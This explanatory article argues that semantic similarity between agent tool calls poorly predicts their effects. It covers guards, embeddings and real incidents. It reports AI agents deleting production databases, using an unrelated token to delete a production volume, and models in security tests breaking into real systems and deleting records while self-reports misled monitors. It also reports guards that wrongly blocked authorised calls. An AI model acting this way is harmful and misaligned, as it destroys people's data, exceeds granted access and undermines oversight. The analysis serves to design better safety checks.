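# Why semantic similarity between actions is a poor proxy for similarity of consequences

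## Tool calls, their effects and the checks placed on them

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so its output can change things outside the conversation, such as files, databases, mail accounts and bank balances. Some of these changes are hard to undo, so developers often put a check between the model and its tools. One easy way to build a check is to compare each new action with actions already judged safe or forbidden, and allow it if it reads much like a safe one. But two actions can read almost alike and have very different effects. For example, a command that deletes a practice database may differ by a single word from one that deletes a company's customer records.

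Such checks matter more as agents do more than read data. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts 177,436 publicly available agent tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the model. Action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. These shares are approximate because Stein inferred use from download counts, which do not measure how often agents call a tool. The incidents behind Stein's concern include agents deleting live databases.

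### From request to effect

A language model produces text and nothing else. To let it act, a developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema (a specification of the arguments that the tool accepts). A *tool call* is a structured request by the agent to run one of these functions, with the tool's name and the arguments filled in. For an agent that works on databases it might look like this:

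```
{"tool": "run_sql",
 "arguments": {"database": "shop_test",
               "statement": "DROP TABLE orders"}}
```

In the most common arrangement described in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer's application reads the arguments from the model's request, runs the operation and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model answers without calling a tool. The model receives only the tool's schema and results, never its code. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, works in much the same way. It also lets a tool's publisher attach notes on the tool's behavior, but applications must treat those notes as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

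What a call does depends on where it runs. Let $a$ be the action, meaning the tool call, and let $s$ be the *state*: everything about the environment that affects what the call does, including data, settings, credentials and backups. Then

$$s' = T(s, a)$$

where $s'$ is the state afterwards and $T$ is the rule by which the environment turns one into the other. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests, implements this literally. The contents of its databases are the state, and a Python function takes the state and a call and returns a new state, plus an observation for the agent. The agent cannot look into the databases except through its calls.

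In a live system, customers and other programs keep changing the environment while the agent works, so comparing $s'$ with $s$ would attribute their changes to the agent. The *consequence* of a call is therefore the difference it makes to the environment, now and later, compared with not making it. To find it, one compares $T(s, a)$ with $T(s, \varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ stands for making no call, and then compares the states that follow from each.

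The text of a call specifies $a$ but not $s$. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates whether a call is well-formed from whether it is permitted. A request to cancel a flight can be well-formed even though the plane has already left. The *surface form* of a call, the way it is written, can also make it look worse than it is. *Lumen-bench* (2026) gives the example of a call that filters candidates by a field that no candidate record contains, which looks harmful but changes nothing. A model can also write a careful refusal and then issue a call that deletes a file of evidence. To learn what such calls would do, the researchers had to run stored calls against a representative state and see what changed.

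*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) makes the point more generally. The harm in a piece of content, such as a defamatory sentence or a leaked secret, depends only on the output, so a classifier can in principle learn it from labelled outputs. The harm in an action also depends on what authority the user granted, and on whether the instruction came from the user or from text that an attacker planted in a tool's result. The emitted text contains neither fact, so no function of that text can determine whether the action is harmful. The argument is about authority, but it also applies to any state that the call doesn't mention, such as the contents of a database.

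### Guards and their two errors

A *guard* is any component that judges a proposed tool call after the model requests it and before the application runs it. In Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, an event fires before each tool call, and code attached to that event can act as a guard by blocking the call. A guard may be a list of rules, a comparison with past calls, a second language model or a person. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to deny a call.

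Guards differ a good deal in what they get to look at. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, define the task as computing a safety label

$$y = f(a, H, u, D)$$

from the proposed call $a$, the history $H$ of earlier calls and results, the user's request $u$ and, where available, the tool descriptions $D$. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) is also a language model. Its input is the original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the complete arguments, the tool's schema and some notes on effects. It returns Allow or Block, and an error or a timeout counts as Block. Both guards see far more than the bare call. But $s$ is not on either list, and a fact about the state reaches these guards only if an earlier step or a note happens to contain it.

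A guard can make two kinds of error: a *false allow*, when it lets a harmful call through, and a *false block*, when it stops a harmless one. *AgentGuardian* (2026) reports the rates of these errors as the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate, terms taken from access control. The false rejection rate is the share of benign samples that are wrongly blocked. Either error is easy to eliminate if the other is ignored. For example, a guard that blocks every call has no false allows but is unusable.

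*TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of agents under manipulative conversation, shows how much harm false blocks can do. It compared two guards, PG-Checklist, which blocked 32.2% of the calls it checked, and Tool-Guard, which blocked 7.1%. In 101 benign episodes (8.1%), PG-Checklist stopped an authorised call and never afterwards approved it, and the agent failed its task in 100 of them. Tool-Guard had no such episodes, although it intervened in 2.6% of benign episodes. An intervention there need not be a mistake, since an agent on a benign task may have skipped a required confirmation, and its call can pass once the customer has confirmed.

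### Embeddings and cosine similarity

To compare texts by meaning, software first converts each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a trained model assigns so that texts used in similar ways get similar lists. The two current models in OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings* produce 1,536 and 3,072 numbers per text by default.

The guide recommends comparing embeddings by *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them. For two embeddings $u$ and $v$ it is

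$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies their lengths. Two dimensions are enough to see how it behaves. Take $u = (4, 3)$ and $v = (3, 4)$, each of length 5. The numerator is $4 \times 3 + 3 \times 4 = 24$, the denominator is 25, and the similarity is 0.96, which is an angle of about 16 degrees. For $u$ and $w = (-3, 4)$ the numerator is $-12 + 12 = 0$, so the similarity is 0 and the two stand at right angles. Doubling $u$ to $(8, 6)$ changes neither result, because only direction counts; two embeddings that point the same way have a similarity of 1. With 1,536 numbers the sum is longer and the method is the same. (OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1, so there the division drops out.)

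A *similarity gate* is a check that allows or blocks a call when its cosine similarity to a stored text passes a threshold. Suppose $u$ is the embedding of a call that a reviewer approved, and the threshold is 0.9. A new call with embedding $v$ scores 0.96 and runs, while a call with embedding $w$ scores 0 and does not. A gate can also store forbidden calls and block any new call that scores high against them. OpenAI's guide describes a similar method for sorting texts without training examples, which embeds a short description of each class, embeds the new text, and chooses the class with the highest similarity. This is sensible for product reviews, because everything that makes a review positive or negative is in its words. But a gate for tool calls doesn't include $s$ in the calculation unless somebody has written it into the text.

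### The orders example

In this invented example, an online shop has two databases, `shop_test` for trying out changes and `shop_prod` for real customers, each with a table called `orders`. The table in `shop_test` has 40 generated rows, and a developer can rebuild it in two minutes. The one in `shop_prod` has 2,000,000 rows and gains 500 orders an hour. The last backup of `shop_prod` is six hours old, so restoring it after a loss would recover all but the latest $6 \times 500 = 3{,}000$ orders.

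The state includes the age of the backup as well as the rows. Half an hour after a fresh backup, the same deletion would lose 250 orders. Planners call the limit they set on such losses a recovery point objective. NIST's *RPO*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines it as the point in time to which data must be recovered after an outage. A shop that must recover data to within the last hour could not do so from the original backup.

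Suppose losing the test table does 1 unit of harm and losing the production table does 10,000. This ratio is an assumption, but not an extreme one. If one unit is the two minutes needed for the rebuild, 10,000 units are about 333 hours of work, or just under seven minutes for each lost order. One unit is small enough to treat as harmless, so blocking a call that would do only that much harm counts as a false block.

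The agent may propose any of four calls:

| Call | Database | Statement | Result | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `shop_test` | `DROP TABLE orders` | 40 generated rows go; two minutes to rebuild | 1 |
| B | `shop_prod` | `DROP TABLE orders` | 3,000 orders go for good | 10,000 |
| C | `$SHOP_DB` | `DROP TABLE orders` | as A or as B, depending on the variable | 1 or 10,000 |
| D | `shop_prod` | `DELETE FROM orders` | the table stays, empty; 3,000 orders go for good | 10,000 |

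A and B use the same tool and the same statement, and differ in only one argument. Labelling tools by their effects does not help much here. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) sorts calls into pure, read, write and destructive, and requires the user's confirmation before any destructive call. Such a scheme could correctly label B and D as destructive, but it would give A the same label.

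In C, an environment variable determines which database is used. An environment variable is a setting stored outside a program that the program looks up when it runs. Keeping database addresses in such variables is ordinary practice, and The Twelve-Factor App's *III. Config*, a guideline for building web software, recommends it so that the code stays the same in testing and in production. The text of C is therefore identical whether the result is harmless or ruinous. A person who reads the call before approving it sees the variable's name but not its value.

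*SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 pairs of situations. Both halves of a pair have the same task, earlier observations and tool call, but they differ in a single fact about the state that makes the call safe in one and unsafe in the other. The researchers gave six language models the full situation, including this fact, and asked for a verdict. The rate of Block verdicts was 53 to 73 percentage points higher for the unsafe halves than for the safe ones, depending on the model. So the models used the fact, though far from perfectly. A guard that reads only the call would show no difference, because its input is the same in both halves.

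D avoids the word "drop", and in PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, it is a different operation from B. According to PostgreSQL's *DROP TABLE* documentation, that command removes the table itself along with its indexes, triggers and constraints. According to the *DELETE* documentation, a delete with no condition removes every row but leaves a valid, empty table. The difference is trivial to the shop, which loses the same 3,000 orders either way. Dropping a table requires ownership of the table or its schema, or superuser rights, while deleting its rows requires only the privilege to delete. An account may therefore be able to run D but not B.

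A check should tell A from B, handle C, and treat D like B. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) contrasts existing guards, which enforce written rules or estimate the chance of reaching an unsafe state, with its own design, which evaluates a call against the real state of the system. Adding measures of side effects gives four kinds of check to compare. Text-comparing checks, including the similarity gate, compare the wording of a call with rules or past cases. Consequence models predict the state a call will produce, or the risks in that state. Impact measures calculate how much an action changes what can still be achieved or reached, relative to a baseline such as doing nothing. State-aware checks query the live environment before deciding on a call.

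## How near-identical calls come to have very different effects

The orders example is invented, but its calls have real counterparts. In some of the real incidents a person typed the command, and in others an AI agent issued it. This makes little difference to the outcome, because a server runs a command in the same way whoever sent it. Text and effect can come apart in five ways:

| How text and effect come apart | In the orders example |
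|---|---|
| One argument differs | A and B, which name `shop_test` and `shop_prod` |
| The text is the same and the state differs | C, whose variable may point to either database |
| A harmless-sounding command carries a destructive setting | A command that compares table layouts, but first empties a database it uses as scratch space |
| The call reaches further than its name suggests | Deleting a "test" disk that also holds `shop_prod` |
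| Different texts have the same effect | B and D, which both lose 3,000 orders |

In most of these cases, the harmful call looks like a safe one, so a similarity gate that stores approved calls would tend to let it through. A gate that stores forbidden calls would miss a harmful call that has the same effect as one of them but different text. Companies and users mostly write up incidents that went badly, so the cases show how such failures happen but not how often.

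### One argument differs

GitLab runs a website on which programmers store and develop code. In January 2017 the site's database ran on two servers whose names differed by one character. The primary, `db1.cluster.gitlab.com`, handled all the traffic. The secondary, `db2.cluster.gitlab.com`, held a copy and could take over if the primary failed.

According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), heavy load that evening broke the copying from db1 to db2. Restarting it required emptying the database directory on db2 and copying everything again. At about 23:00 UTC an engineer emptied that directory, which did no harm because db1 still had all the data. The copying program then hung without a useful message. At about 23:30 an engineer, wondering whether the earlier attempts had left stray files on db2, set out to empty its directory again but ran the command on db1 by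 mistake. The engineer stopped the command within a second or two of noticing, but only about 4.5 GB of some 300 GB was left, according to GitLab's first notice of the incident (2017).

The size of the loss now depended on the backups, and the engineers did not know what condition they were in. The daily backup job had been failing because it used an older version of the database software than the database did, and a mail server had rejected the emails that should have reported the failures. GitLab had never switched on disk snapshots for its database servers. The best remaining copy was one that an engineer had happened to make at about 17:20 to load into a test environment, and the next best was almost 24 hours old. GitLab lost what users had added to the database after 17:20, which it estimated at about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts, and the site was down for about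 18 hours.

The post-mortem does not include the command, and whether the text of the two deletions differed depends on what counts as the call. If an agent's tool took the server as an argument, the harmless deletion and the disastrous one would differ by a single character. But an engineer already connected to a server can type the same command on either one, and only the prompt shows which server it is. GitLab planned, among other fixes, to make those prompts easier to tell apart.

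Four weeks later, on 28 February, a command with one wrong argument took down Amazon S3, a storage service on which many websites and other Amazon services depend. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* (2017), a team was investigating slow billing, and an authorised member ran a command from an established playbook to remove a few servers from a subsystem that the billing process uses. Because of the wrong argument, the command removed more servers than intended.

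The extra servers supported two other subsystems, one that tracks where every stored object is and one that allocates space for new objects. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 did not work normally again until 1:54 PM. For the first two hours, AWS could not update its public status page because the page's administration console depended on S3.

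AWS published neither the command nor the mistaken input, so outsiders can't tell how much the text differed from the correct version. That difference would be a poor guide to the damage anyway, because the damage depended on which subsystems used the servers and how much spare capacity they had. AWS's tool now removes servers more slowly and blocks any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity.

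### The same text in a different state

Steam, a program from the company Valve for buying and playing games, once had this line in its Linux startup script:

```
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

Here `rm -rf` deletes files, folders and everything inside them, and `$STEAMROOT` is a variable that should hold the location of Steam's folder. Normally the line empties that folder. But if the variable is empty, the target becomes `"/"*`, which stands for everything from the top of the file system down.

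In January 2015, a Linux user known as keyvin moved the Steam folder and started Steam. By keyvin's account, quoted in TechRaptor, Steam could not find the folder, even after keyvin pointed it to the new location, and then crashed. On the next start, Steam reinstalled itself and seemed to work, but it had deleted everything on the system that belonged to keyvin, including the contents of a 3-terabyte external drive used for backups. CIO's *Scary Steam for Linux bug erases all the personal files* explained that the operating system survived because Steam could delete only files the user had permission to change. Kotaku reported that keyvin had most of the data in cloud storage.

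TweakTown reported that Valve had confirmed the bug affected a "handful of users". Within days, a reader commenting on GamingOnLinux's *Steam has a rather silly bug and it can remove your files* (2015) quoted the repaired script from Steam's test version, which runs the line only if the variable is not empty. The repair checks only this one fact about the state. If the variable were mistakenly set to the user's home folder, the test would pass and the line would delete everything in that folder.

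AI agents can make the same mistake with databases. Many projects keep their environment variables, including the database's address, in a file named `.env`. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, describes an agent that was working on a request about one database field and dropped 87 tables. The `.env` file pointed at the production database, and the tool didn't check for this. This is a real instance of call C from the orders example. Tools of this kind warn before they destroy data, but Madden points out that when no person is there to answer, the error message includes the flag that overrides the warning. Madden works for Prisma, which makes such a tool and was promoting a new version without the most dangerous commands. The case comes from a bug report about Claude Code.

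A state can also differ in whether the target is real. In cybersecurity tests, Claude models had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which models then broke into real systems. A call with the same text can be a legitimate exercise against a practice machine or an intrusion against a company's machine.

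In one of these incidents, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the company as real in its written reasoning, but treated it as part of the exercise because the name matched and the test network could reach it. The model almost never questioned this assumption, and it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

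In July, Anthropic attributed the three incidents it then knew of mainly to operational failures, in which the models mistook real systems for simulated ones. It withdrew that explanation in September because the explanation relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Claude Mythos 5, for example, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. But when Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same tool results one at a time, without the earlier context, they were much more likely to identify a real system. In reruns with clearer evidence, Mythos 5 behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So missing information about whether the system was real does not fully explain what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic also found that a monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident, because it accepted the model's claim that the environment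 was simulated. A guard that relies only on the agent's description of the system's state can fail in the same way.

### A harmless-sounding command with a destructive setting

The command `prisma migrate diff` compares two versions of a database's structure. The software company Wisp lost a database to it, and later wrote in *How to Give Claude Code Production Access Without Destroying Your Database* that the command "sounds like a read operation".

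The danger comes from how Prisma makes the comparison. A project's migrations are files of commands that build the database's structure when run in order. To find out what structure they produce, Prisma runs all of them in a scratch database, the *shadow database*, and examines the result. Prisma usually creates and deletes this database itself. If the hosting company does not allow that, the developer has to supply one, and Prisma empties it at the start of each run without asking. Prisma's documentation page *About the shadow database* warns against using the main database's address for the shadow database, since this might delete all the data.

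In the orders example the call might look like this:

```
prisma migrate diff --from-migrations ./migrations
  --to-schema-datamodel schema.prisma
  --shadow-database-url <address>
```

If the call uses the address of `shop_test`, a developer has to do the two-minute rebuild, but if it uses the address of `shop_prod`, the shop loses 3,000 orders. A and B differ in a similar way, but `DROP TABLE` at least alerts the reader to check the database's name, whereas "diff" gives them much less reason to.

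In July 2026 a developer connected Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, directly to the live database of a personal website. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, gives the fullest account. The developer was reworking the site's comparison pages and had allowed the agent to run commands and repair the database's structure on its own. Within about ten minutes, the agent ran `prisma migrate diff` with the live database's address as the shadow database. Prisma reset all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from an out-of-date folder of migrations. The reset erased almost 130 records of software tools, 21 comparison configurations, and the site's users and their reviews. Two tables were missing from the old migrations, so Prisma did not recreate them even as empty tables. The agent then told the developer that it had destroyed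 the database.

The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content. All of these details come from one Reddit user's post and the agent's messages. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the event to 28 July. One report in that entry puts it in early August, which can't be right because Antipov and Madden both described it on 30 July.

The mechanism is better established than the details of this story, because Prisma documents it and other users have made the same mistake. *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post on the hosting company Railway's user forum, reports that someone ran the same command with the production address in the same setting, and that a database that had been healthy moments earlier then had no tables.

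No public evidence shows why Claude Opus 5 chose that address. Antipov says the agent mistook production for a temporary environment. But the agent had the address, and the warning was in Prisma's public documentation, so it could have checked both before running the command.

### A call that reaches further than its name suggests

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies and kept its database with Railway. On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate version of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a problem with a credential. To fix this, the agent took a Railway access token from an unrelated file and sent Railway a request containing this instruction:

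```
volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")
```

A volume is a unit of storage, much like a disk. The call contains only an identifier and nothing about staging or production. This volume held the production database. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the deletion took nine seconds.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes the long confession the agent wrote when Crane asked for an explanation. The agent wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether other environments used the same volume. The confession is weak evidence of what led to the call. Futurism considered Crane's account not wholly reliable because it depends so heavily on the agent's diagnosis of itself. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautioned that a model can produce apologetic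 text to please a user without understanding what it did.

Railway confirmed the parts that do not depend on the agent's explanation. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Abdelwahab gives the text of the call and says that the agent found the token on the user's machine and used it on a production volume. Abdelwahab also reports a fact about the system's state that neither the call nor its name reveals: customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's dashboard, while the same deletion through the API, the interface for programs, took effect at once.

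Crane and Railway disagree about the token and the backups. AI Incident Database's *Report 7311* (2026), which reposts a trade news story, says PocketOS had created the token only to manage web domains and Railway had no way to limit what such a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating one did not make the right choice obvious. According to PC Gamer, Crane also admitted that keeping a production key on the company's computer was a mistake. Crane said Railway stored the backups on the same volume as the data, so the call deleted both. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site.

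Reports also conflict on the date and the recovery. The reposted story gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but 25 April 2026 was a Saturday, and the same story places the incident one day after an announcement of 23 April, so Live Science's date of 24 April is correct. According to the story, recovery was expected to take weeks, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a message in which Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab says the customer has all of it back. Before the recovery, PocketOS had a 30-hour outage and worked from a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

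Railway then changed the API so that it, too, waits 48 hours before deleting. The same call that caused the outage can now be undone, so a guard that had stored it as irreversible would be out of date. In terms of the orders example, $T$ has changed while $a$ has stayed the same.

### Different texts with the same effect

Calls B and D cost the shop the same 3,000 orders in different words, and real tools offer many more ways to destroy data. Madden's article covers several, most of them for use on development databases:

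| Command | Normal use | What it can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| `prisma migrate reset` | Starting a development database from scratch | Everything in the database |
| `prisma db push --accept-data-loss` | Making a development database match the structure in the code | Data that no longer fits that structure |
| `drizzle-kit push --force` | The same, with a different tool | The same |
| `prisma migrate diff` with a shadow database | Comparing two structures | Everything in the database at the shadow address |
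| `DELETE` without a condition | Emptying a table | Every row in the table |

None of these commands contains the word "drop", and only one contains "delete".

Prisma has closed some of these routes one at a time. Since version 6.15, when its tool detects that an agent is running one of its most destructive commands, it blocks the command until a person consents. Prisma 8 has no reset command, and developers can set it to reject a `DELETE` without a condition. But Madden concedes that no tool can stop a process with production credentials from opening its own connection to the database and running any command. The dashboard's 48-hour delay similarly failed to protect PocketOS because the agent's request went through the API.

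Calls that initially leave a business in the same position can also differ in whether it can recover. Shortly after the PocketOS incident, another Railway customer lost the tables of a production database, which held bookings and financial records, to a `DROP SCHEMA CASCADE` command. This command deletes a named group of tables and everything that depends on them. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the customer, docrocket-mad, pointed to the PocketOS recovery and asked Railway for the same. A forum reply said that Railway keeps a snapshot in case someone deletes a volume, but can't reverse a command run inside a live database unless the customer has made backups. PocketOS got its data back after losing an entire volume, but Railway could not restore this customer's tables even though the volume was intact. This is one user's report, and the person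 who replied may not work for Railway. Still, it shows why B and D are equivalent only while the same backup covers both. If the shop's provider could restore dropped tables but not deleted rows, D would be the worse call.

### Whether anyone could have looked

A guard that read only the text of these calls would have missed most of the deciding facts. The people and agents who issued them could usually have found out more:

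| Incident | Deciding fact | In the text of the call? | Could someone have looked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | The engineer was working on db1 | Only if the call names the server | Yes, at the prompt |
| Amazon S3 | Other subsystems needed the servers | No | Yes, and the tool now checks capacity |
| Steam | The variable was empty | No | The script could have, but not the user |
| 87 dropped tables | `.env` pointed at production | No | Yes, in the file |
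| Claude security tests | The targets were real | Only in part, through names and addresses | Yes, though the instructions were misleading |
| 22 reset tables | The shadow address was the live database's | Yes, for a reader who recognises the address | Yes |
| PocketOS | The volume held production data | No, only an identifier | Probably |

Keyvin comes closest to not having the fact at all, because a user who starts a game launcher never sees the script. The Claude models in the security tests were also poorly informed at first, because their instructions wrongly ruled out internet access and did not list the systems that belonged to the exercise. But they had hours of evidence to the contrary, and one, an internal research model, eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped. This may have been luck, because the same model carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns.

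The entry for PocketOS is less certain. The token gave access to everything in the account, so the agent could probably have looked up in Railway which service used the volume. The only evidence that it didn't check is its confession. Separate credentials for staging would have prevented it from deleting the production volume even if it didn't check.

A guard has to obtain the deciding fact and also give it the right weight. Mythos 5 had evidence that its surroundings were real but carried on, and the language models in the SameFact tests sometimes approved an unsafe call even when they had the deciding fact.

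Whether the data could be recovered was the hardest thing to find out beforehand. GitLab assumed it had working backups, but when its engineers looked, the storage bucket was empty. Crane thought the recent backups were gone, but Railway recovered the data. The orders example gives the age of the last backup as six hours. An agent or guard in a real company would have to find out that age, and might also have to test whether the backup can be restored.

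## What text embeddings capture about a tool call

Calls A and B differ only in the database name, so an *encoder*, the model that turns a text into an embedding, will usually place them close together. This is normal behavior that follows from how encoders combine words and what developers train them to do.

### From tokens to one vector

An encoder first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It usually keeps common words whole but splits rare names and long numbers. For example, `shop_test` might become `shop`, `_` and `test`, so it differs from `shop_prod` only in the last token.

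Each token then gets a vector, which a series of layers adjusts using the tokens around it. The vector for `orders` after `DROP TABLE` therefore differs from its vector in a sentence about a restaurant. Finally, *pooling* reduces these vectors to one. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, mention three common methods: averaging the vectors, keeping only the vector for a special token at the start, or keeping only the one for the last token.

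Averaging is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a call has $n$ tokens whose vectors all have length 1 and stand at right angles to each other. A second call differs in one token, and the old and new vectors of that token have cosine $c$. The two calls share the other $n-1$ tokens, so

$$\cos(A, B) = \frac{(n-1) + c}{n} = 1 - \frac{1-c}{n}$$

The values in this calculation are invented for illustration. With 20 tokens and a cosine of 0.6 between `test` and `prod`, the calls have a similarity of 0.98. The similarity would be 0.95 if the two words were unrelated ($c = 0$) and 0.90 if they pointed in opposite directions ($c = -1$). Adding 40 tokens of identical comments and formatting to both calls would raise the 0.98 to 0.993.

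Real encoders can produce higher or lower similarities than this. Token vectors from the same text often point in roughly similar directions, which raises the similarity. If all the other pairs of different tokens had a cosine of 0.5, the 20-token calls would score 0.998. Context lowers the similarity, because a new name also changes the vectors of the tokens around it. If the vectors for each of the 19 shared tokens had a cosine of 0.95 between the two calls, the original 0.98 would drop to 0.93.

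Some tokens also affect an embedding more than others. *LLMLog* (2025), a method for sorting log messages, gives an example with averaged word vectors. The long server address `com.cse.ust.hk:8080` outweighs the short word beside it, so a line containing GET can be the closest match for a line containing POST. GET normally reads data from a web server, while POST sends data and often changes something.

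A plain average of word vectors ignores word order. Copying `shop_prod` to `shop_test` refreshes the practice data, while copying `shop_test` to `shop_prod` replaces the real orders with 40 generated rows. The two commands contain the same words, so their averages would be identical if each word's vector didn't depend on context. Real encoders also use each token's position and will give the two commands somewhat different embeddings, but how different depends on training.

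### What training rewards

Developers train encoders largely on pairs of related texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it. In their standard setup, Ralev and colleagues used 100,000 examples from Natural Questions, a public collection of this kind. For a question $q_i$ with the matching passage $p_i$, training reduces the loss

$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(q_i, p_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(q_i, p_j)/\tau}}$$

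where the sum runs over all the passages in the same batch and $\tau$, here 0.1, controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in cosine. The loss falls as the matching passage pulls ahead of the others. Most of the others are about something else, so an encoder can do well by recognising the topic. It would pay a penalty for placing A beside B only if the training data contained such a pair and marked the two as different.

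This is what users want for most purposes. An engineer who searches old incident reports for a dropped `orders` table should find reports about both test and production databases. Human ratings of similarity work similarly. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, summarises the scale behind a standard benchmark, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Texts that are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information get 0.6, and texts that only share a topic get 0.2. A and B arguably deserve at least 0.6.

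A raw cosine similarity is also hard to interpret without knowing how high the same encoder scores unrelated texts. *Exploring Semantic Stability Across Reviews in the Linux Kernel* (2026) compared successive versions of Linux kernel submissions. When someone had edited the text between versions, the mean similarity was 0.990, but random pairs also scored 0.909.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that cosine similarity can be arbitrary in simple linear models of the kind used for recommendations. These models multiply a list of numbers for the user by another for the item. Stretching a dimension in the first list and shrinking it to match in the second changes the cosines between items but not the predictions. The loss above contains the cosine itself, so the cosines of an encoder trained with it aren't arbitrary in this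 way. They measure relatedness as the training pairs define it.

### Controlled edits to sentences

Researchers test which differences an encoder registers by changing one thing in a sentence and measuring how far the embedding moves. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) automates the change by converting a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, editing the graph, and generating a new sentence from it. An encoder fails if it places the edited sentence as close to the original as a true paraphrase, or closer.

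The last column gives the average failure rate for each edit. The tool calls are invented counterparts, which Li and colleagues did not test.

| Edit | What changes | A similar change to a tool call | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | A word becomes its opposite | `enable_backups` becomes `disable_backups` | 31% |
| Negation | A statement gains a "not" | `--dry-run` becomes `--no-dry-run` | 29% |
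| Role swap | Two participants trade places | The source and target of a copy trade places | 21% |
| Underspecification | A detail disappears | A `DELETE` loses its condition | 10% |
| Hypernym | A word becomes more general, as when "snake" becomes "animal" | A folder becomes the folder above it | 9% |

These rates depend on the paraphrases as well as the edits. In one of the two datasets, the paraphrases used nearly the same words as the originals, and most of the 29 encoders scored above 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In the other, the paraphrases used quite different words, and scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.80. The second dataset is closer to tool calls, where a harmless call may look unlike the approved one and a harmful call may look almost identical to it.

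The best encoder on the two datasets combined was sentence-t5-large, with 0.87. Performance on MTEB, a leading benchmark of embedding tasks, was only a moderate guide to performance here (rank correlation 0.54), and the tested model with the highest MTEB score ranked well down the list.

Negation is the most thoroughly studied of these edits. Cao gives the example of the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", a paraphrase of it, and its negation. Eight of nine recent encoders scored the negation as more similar to the headline than the paraphrase was, and the ninth gave both the same score. For example, gte-base-en-v1.5 gave the paraphrase 0.82 and the negation 0.94. On a larger set of sentence pairs, the paraphrase scored higher than the negation 77% of the time when people had rated the pair as nearly equivalent, but only about half the time when they had rated it one step lower.

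Cao also proposed a repair that leaves the encoder unchanged. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so one can measure how much each dimension contributes to telling paraphrases from negations. Let $\bar v^k$ be the average amount that dimension $k$ adds to the cosine of the paraphrase minus the amount it adds to that of the negation, rescaled so that the largest value is 1. The dimension then gets the weight

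$$w^k = \frac{e^{a \bar v^k}}{\sum_i e^{a \bar v^i}}$$

where a larger $a$ puts more emphasis on negation. Cao reports significant improvements on both simple and complex negation tasks. But the new weights are only for such tasks, and other tasks keep the original embedding, because topic matters more there. The method also assumes that the embedding already contains the distinction somewhere. Turning up a dimension doesn't help if pooling has lost the difference.

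A small edit is harder to detect in a longer text, as the averaging calculation suggests. Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, inserted either "not" or a harmless article into Dutch and English sentences, and measured how much the similarity scores for the two kinds of edit overlapped. The overlap ranges from 0, where the encoder separates them completely, to 1, where it doesn't separate them at all. On web sentences, the best Dutch encoder had an overlap of 0.09 for short ones and 0.29 for all lengths. Some encoders stayed above 0.9 throughout. The models are fairly old and the insertions often produced bad grammar, so these results are better evidence about the effect of length than about today's best encoders.

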